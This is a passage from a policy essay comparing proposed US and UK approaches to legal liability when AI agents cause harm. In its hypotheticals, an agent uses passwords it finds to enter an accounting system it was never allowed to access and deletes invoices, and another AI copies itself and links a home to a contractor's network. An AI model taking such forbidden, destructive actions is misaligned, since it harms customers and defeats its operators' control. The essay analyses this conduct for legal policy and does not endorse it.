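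A developer would be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be convicted for less blameworthy conduct than an operator. Hawley's summary, "reckless design", suggests a higher standard. The lower standard makes sense for a large laboratory that measures its models' hacking skills. It is harsher on a founder who builds an agent around someone else's model, if the founder also counts as a developer.

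Both rules could cover individuals, since the present Act applies to "whoever" breaks it. Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage. The bill would give enforcement powers to both federal and state attorneys general. At the start of October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill as introduced, while LaCasse wrote that the senators planned to introduce it.

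### Bills aimed at developers and suppliers

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a draft in October, would go further than Hawley and Murphy's bill by holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would not go as far in another way, because it aims to help injured people win damages, not to punish anyone. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue.

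Whether to impose strict liability or require reasonable care is a central dispute, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), and other proposals take both approaches. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model state law that would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful systems, but only for catastrophic harm. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would combine negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, allowing claims for defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

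*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a narrower duty, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which might include AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, depending on the wording.

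The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, carries by far the heaviest penalty. It would pause advanced AI development and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* compares this to the penalty for designing a rogue nuclear weapon. The bill reaches individuals, since only people can go to prison. But it punishes building forbidden AI, so an engineer whose agents write faulty payment software would not break it.

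Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to extend the state's law on complicity, which already treats anyone who aids a crime as having committed it. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports that Uthmeier's proposal of 8 September would apply this rule to companies with practical control over an AI's design, training, deployment or safety settings when the AI takes part in a crime. If control alone were enough, the proposal would remove the requirement of intent that protects suppliers whose customers turn out to be criminals. It would also not cover many accidents, because it applies only when a crime has been committed.

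Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would instead establish whose agent acted. It covers agents that consumers use for shopping and managing accounts. Suppliers would have to register with the FTC, keep auditable records and, as CyberScoop reports, link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when a properly identified agent does something its user never authorised. Identifying the operator makes it easier to sue them, but the claimant still needs legal grounds to win.

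A related proposal in the Stop Rogue AI Act would improve the evidence available to investigators. The bill directs the government's standards institute to write guidance on tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and on keeping an inventory of agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such logs would have helped an investigator in the case of the online shop.

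| Proposal and status | Who could be liable | What the accuser must show | Defence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators; announced around 30 September | People or companies running an agent that hacks | Reckless deployment, or knowledge that damage will follow | Lack of that state of mind | Criminal penalties and damages |
| The same bill, developers | People or companies that make the agent | They should have known it could hack | Reasonable safeguards | Criminal penalties and damages |
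| CLAIM Act; draft, October | Developers | Harm by the AI | Reasonable care is no defence | Damages |
| Senate duty of care; under negotiation in September | Developers of the most advanced models | Failure to design against catastrophic risks | Challenge in federal court to a blocked release | Government can block a model |
| Sanders–Casar bill; announced in September | People and companies developing advanced AI | Breach of the ban or pause | Conduct outside the ban | Up to 20 years in prison |
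| Florida proposal; early stage in September | Companies with practical control of an AI | The AI took part in a crime | Lack of control | Fines, restitution, court monitoring, suspension of business |
| AI AGENT Act; in a Senate committee since July | Suppliers of consumers' agents | Breach of a duty to users or of registration rules | Approved certification creates a presumption of compliance | Civil penalties, loss of registration |

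### Executives or companies

Hawley and Murphy's bill mixes personal and corporate liability, while other writers favor one or the other. Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the supplement company Nutrafol and invests in Anthropic and xAI, argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026) that executives should be personally accountable because they can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone while risking nothing themselves. He would punish only leaders who know of serious risks and release a system anyway, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems. He leaves open whether the law should be civil or criminal.

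Tsetis bases this on his own experience. American law made him answerable for products that people swallowed, and he writes that this made him worry about dangers missing from the safety checklist. One founder's memory of his own diligence is weaker evidence than the study of New England bankers, but it describes how the threat of liability might work. His proposal is also milder than the law he credits. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which covers supplements, an officer who knew nothing of a violation can be convicted. Tsetis's proposal mostly requires knowledge, so it would give executives less reason to look for problems.

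In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Darryl Slabe (2026), a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes prosecuting the company. In the United States, a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit for its benefit. Under English law, it is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within the scope of their authority, a test that Parliament has recently widened. Slabe explains that both rules require a human with a guilty mind, and there may not be one when an agent acts alone.

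He proposes a new offence modelled on a British one, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. For AI, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company would escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

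Slabe considers a simpler fix, developed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, which is to treat a company's AI as if it were an employee. Slabe rejects it partly because the company would then be guilty no matter how good its safeguards were. He also doubts that damages are enough. Hugging Face never sued OpenAI but formed a partnership with it, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A criminal court could publicly condemn the conduct, restrict a model and supervise the company's reforms, regardless of what the victim wanted.

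This suits a large laboratory, where nobody has to pick one guilty engineer out of hundreds, better than it suits a small firm. The British fraud offence applies only to organisations that meet at least two of three criteria, which are more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. An American law with the same limits would exempt a two-person firm however many customers its agents served. Without such limits, a conviction would fall on a company that is little more than its founder, who could close it and start another.

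### Legal identities for agents

Some scholars think that neither approach will be enough. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI improve their home internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection.

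The article distinguishes two tasks. The first is tying each action to a human who can answer for it, which Warner's bill attempts for consumers' agents. The second is telling the agents themselves apart, so that the law can reward and punish them directly. Arbel and colleagues think the second is necessary because agents will increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, and penalties on humans cannot correct behaviour that the humans never see.

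Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money, sign contracts and appear in court. An AI could act for it only by presenting a secure digital certificate, so every official act would be traceable to the owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid lawsuits and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals.

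The certificate is the more practical half, and a court could use it whether or not agents respond to incentives. The other half works only if agents plan far enough ahead to care about a future fine and the company has enough money for the fine to hurt. A court could collect little more from an A-corp with $500 in its account than from a penniless founder. If the owners also had limited liability, they could create a new A-corp for each risky job. If an agent broke into a system without presenting the certificate, investigators would still have to find its owner in the usual way.

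### Choosing the responsible person by law

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch suggested new negligence offences for careless design, testing and operation of AI. They also suggested that an AI have a "Responsible Person", who would have duties set by statute and could face criminal penalties for failing in them. They thought a coherent case could be made for punishing AI directly, but concluded that these smaller changes to the law on humans would work better.

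This proposal resembles Britain's senior managers regime, but it could apply outside regulated industries. Its value would depend on how specific the duties are. A founder would know how to comply with "test any change that affects a dose" but not with "supervise the agent". A large company might also nominate someone junior. To avoid creating another moral crumple zone, the law would have to require that the person can delay a release and pay for tests.

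Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already assigns responsibility by statute, but takes the opposite approach. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") has immunity from offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding. A company must take responsibility for the car's driving and satisfy the regulator. The user must still ensure that the car is insured and its passengers wear seat belts, and must take over when the car signals them to. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

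Under these rules, a backup driver like the one in the Tempe crash would not necessarily be the obvious defendant. This works for cars because officials must approve each self-driving feature, and the person in the seat chooses little beyond the destination. Nobody approves coding agents this way, and the person who directs one chooses its task, its access and when to release its work. A general immunity would therefore protect people who had made the important decisions. Immunity only for users who keep to settings the supplier has tested would be closer to the logic of the Act.

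### Objections and replies

Liability could discourage people from sharing AI models and software freely. This is a serious worry for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. Under a rule like Hawley and Murphy's, a developer might have to consider whether publishing such a model is ever consistent with taking reasonable precautions. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this argument.

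The objection is weaker against the rule for operators, because a volunteer who publishes code is not running an agent on anyone's systems, and the person who runs the agent knows what access it has. Lawmakers could also copy the European Union, which exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity from its product liability rules. But if developers are protected, the victim of an agent built on a free model may have nobody to sue except a small operator.

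Several Republican senators are more worried about foreign competition. At Hawley's hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Tsetis replies that accountability helped his company by earning consumers' trust. A firm that moved abroad would also usually remain liable in American courts if it kept selling to Americans. This argument is stronger for large companies with American assets than for two founders with few assets, who can move in a week and whose new country may not enforce an American judgment.

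Rules that excuse "reasonable" precautions may also produce compliance theatre, meaning paperwork that looks like safety. Korean companies have already faced this complaint. Warner's bill carries the same risk, because a certifying body's approval would create a presumption that a supplier had complied, and some suppliers would aim for the certificate. Slabe responds that a prosecution would test the safeguards in public, because the company would have to prove that it took reasonable care to prevent the harm. But he expects few convictions, so most companies would never face that test.

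Finally, politicians could choose whom to prosecute. Hawley and Murphy's bill would also let state attorneys general enforce it, and most of them are elected. Florida opened a criminal investigation into AI's role in a university shooting, then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, after fifteen states had demanded records. Those steps may all be justified, but terms such as "reckless" and "practical control" give an ambitious official wide discretion. The founder of a small company would be an easier target than OpenAI because they would have less money for lawyers.

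Congress could reduce this risk by setting a minimum level of harm, as Slabe suggests, and by listing the precautions that count as a defence. It could also rely more on claims by victims, who do not need a prosecutor's permission to sue. Overriding state laws would reduce the number of officials who could abuse their powers, but would leave the choice to a single administration.

### One firm, three proposals

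Suppose two founders run a firm that removes duplicate records from other companies' databases. One directs the agents and the other finds customers. They built their agent on a large developer's model. In a trial run in March, the agent lacked permission for a step, so it used a password it found in a nearby file. The first founder added an instruction never to do this again and carried on.

In May a wholesaler gives the agent a login to its customer list. The agent gets stuck, finds an administrator's password and enters the accounting system, which it was never allowed to access. It deletes two years of invoices. The wholesaler loses $400,000, but the firm has only $50,000.

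| | Founder who directs the agent | Founder who finds customers | The firm | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable if recklessness is enough | Probably not liable | Probably liable as operator, perhaps also as developer | Liable if its safeguards were unreasonable |
| CLAIM Act | Probably not liable under this Act | Not liable under this Act | Liable only if it counts as a developer | Liable even if it was careful |
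| Slabe's corporate offence | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if it counts as a developer, unless it proves reasonable precautions | Guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions |

Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, the trial run in March is the deciding evidence. The founder learned then that the agent would use passwords it came across, and a written instruction was a weak response when the founder could have kept the agent in a copy of the customer's system. If March had gone smoothly, a prosecutor would struggle to prove recklessness. The case against the founder as a developer would be easier, because anyone who builds agents in 2026 should know that agents can use passwords they find. So the definition of "developer" could matter more to the founder than the definition of "reckless".

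The CLAIM Act would be best for the wholesaler. The wholesaler could recover its $400,000 from the model's developer, which is able to pay, and would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. The Act would put little pressure on the founder, even though the founder knew about the March incident and the developer did not. The wholesaler could still sue the firm for negligence or breach of contract and collect up to $50,000. The developer might also use a contract to pass the cost back to the firm. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use contracts to push liability onto small firms that cannot test or fix the underlying model. Here, passing back some of the cost would be fair because the firm could have fixed the problem by restricting the agent's access.

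The offence Slabe proposes might not apply. He would leave the loss threshold to the statute, and $400,000 could fall below it. The firm deployed the agent, but a court would have to decide whether building on another company's model counts as developing it. If so, the firm would have to prove that it took reasonable precautions, and one added sentence in the agent's instructions is unlikely to be enough. The fine and the wholesaler's claim would have to be paid from the same $50,000.
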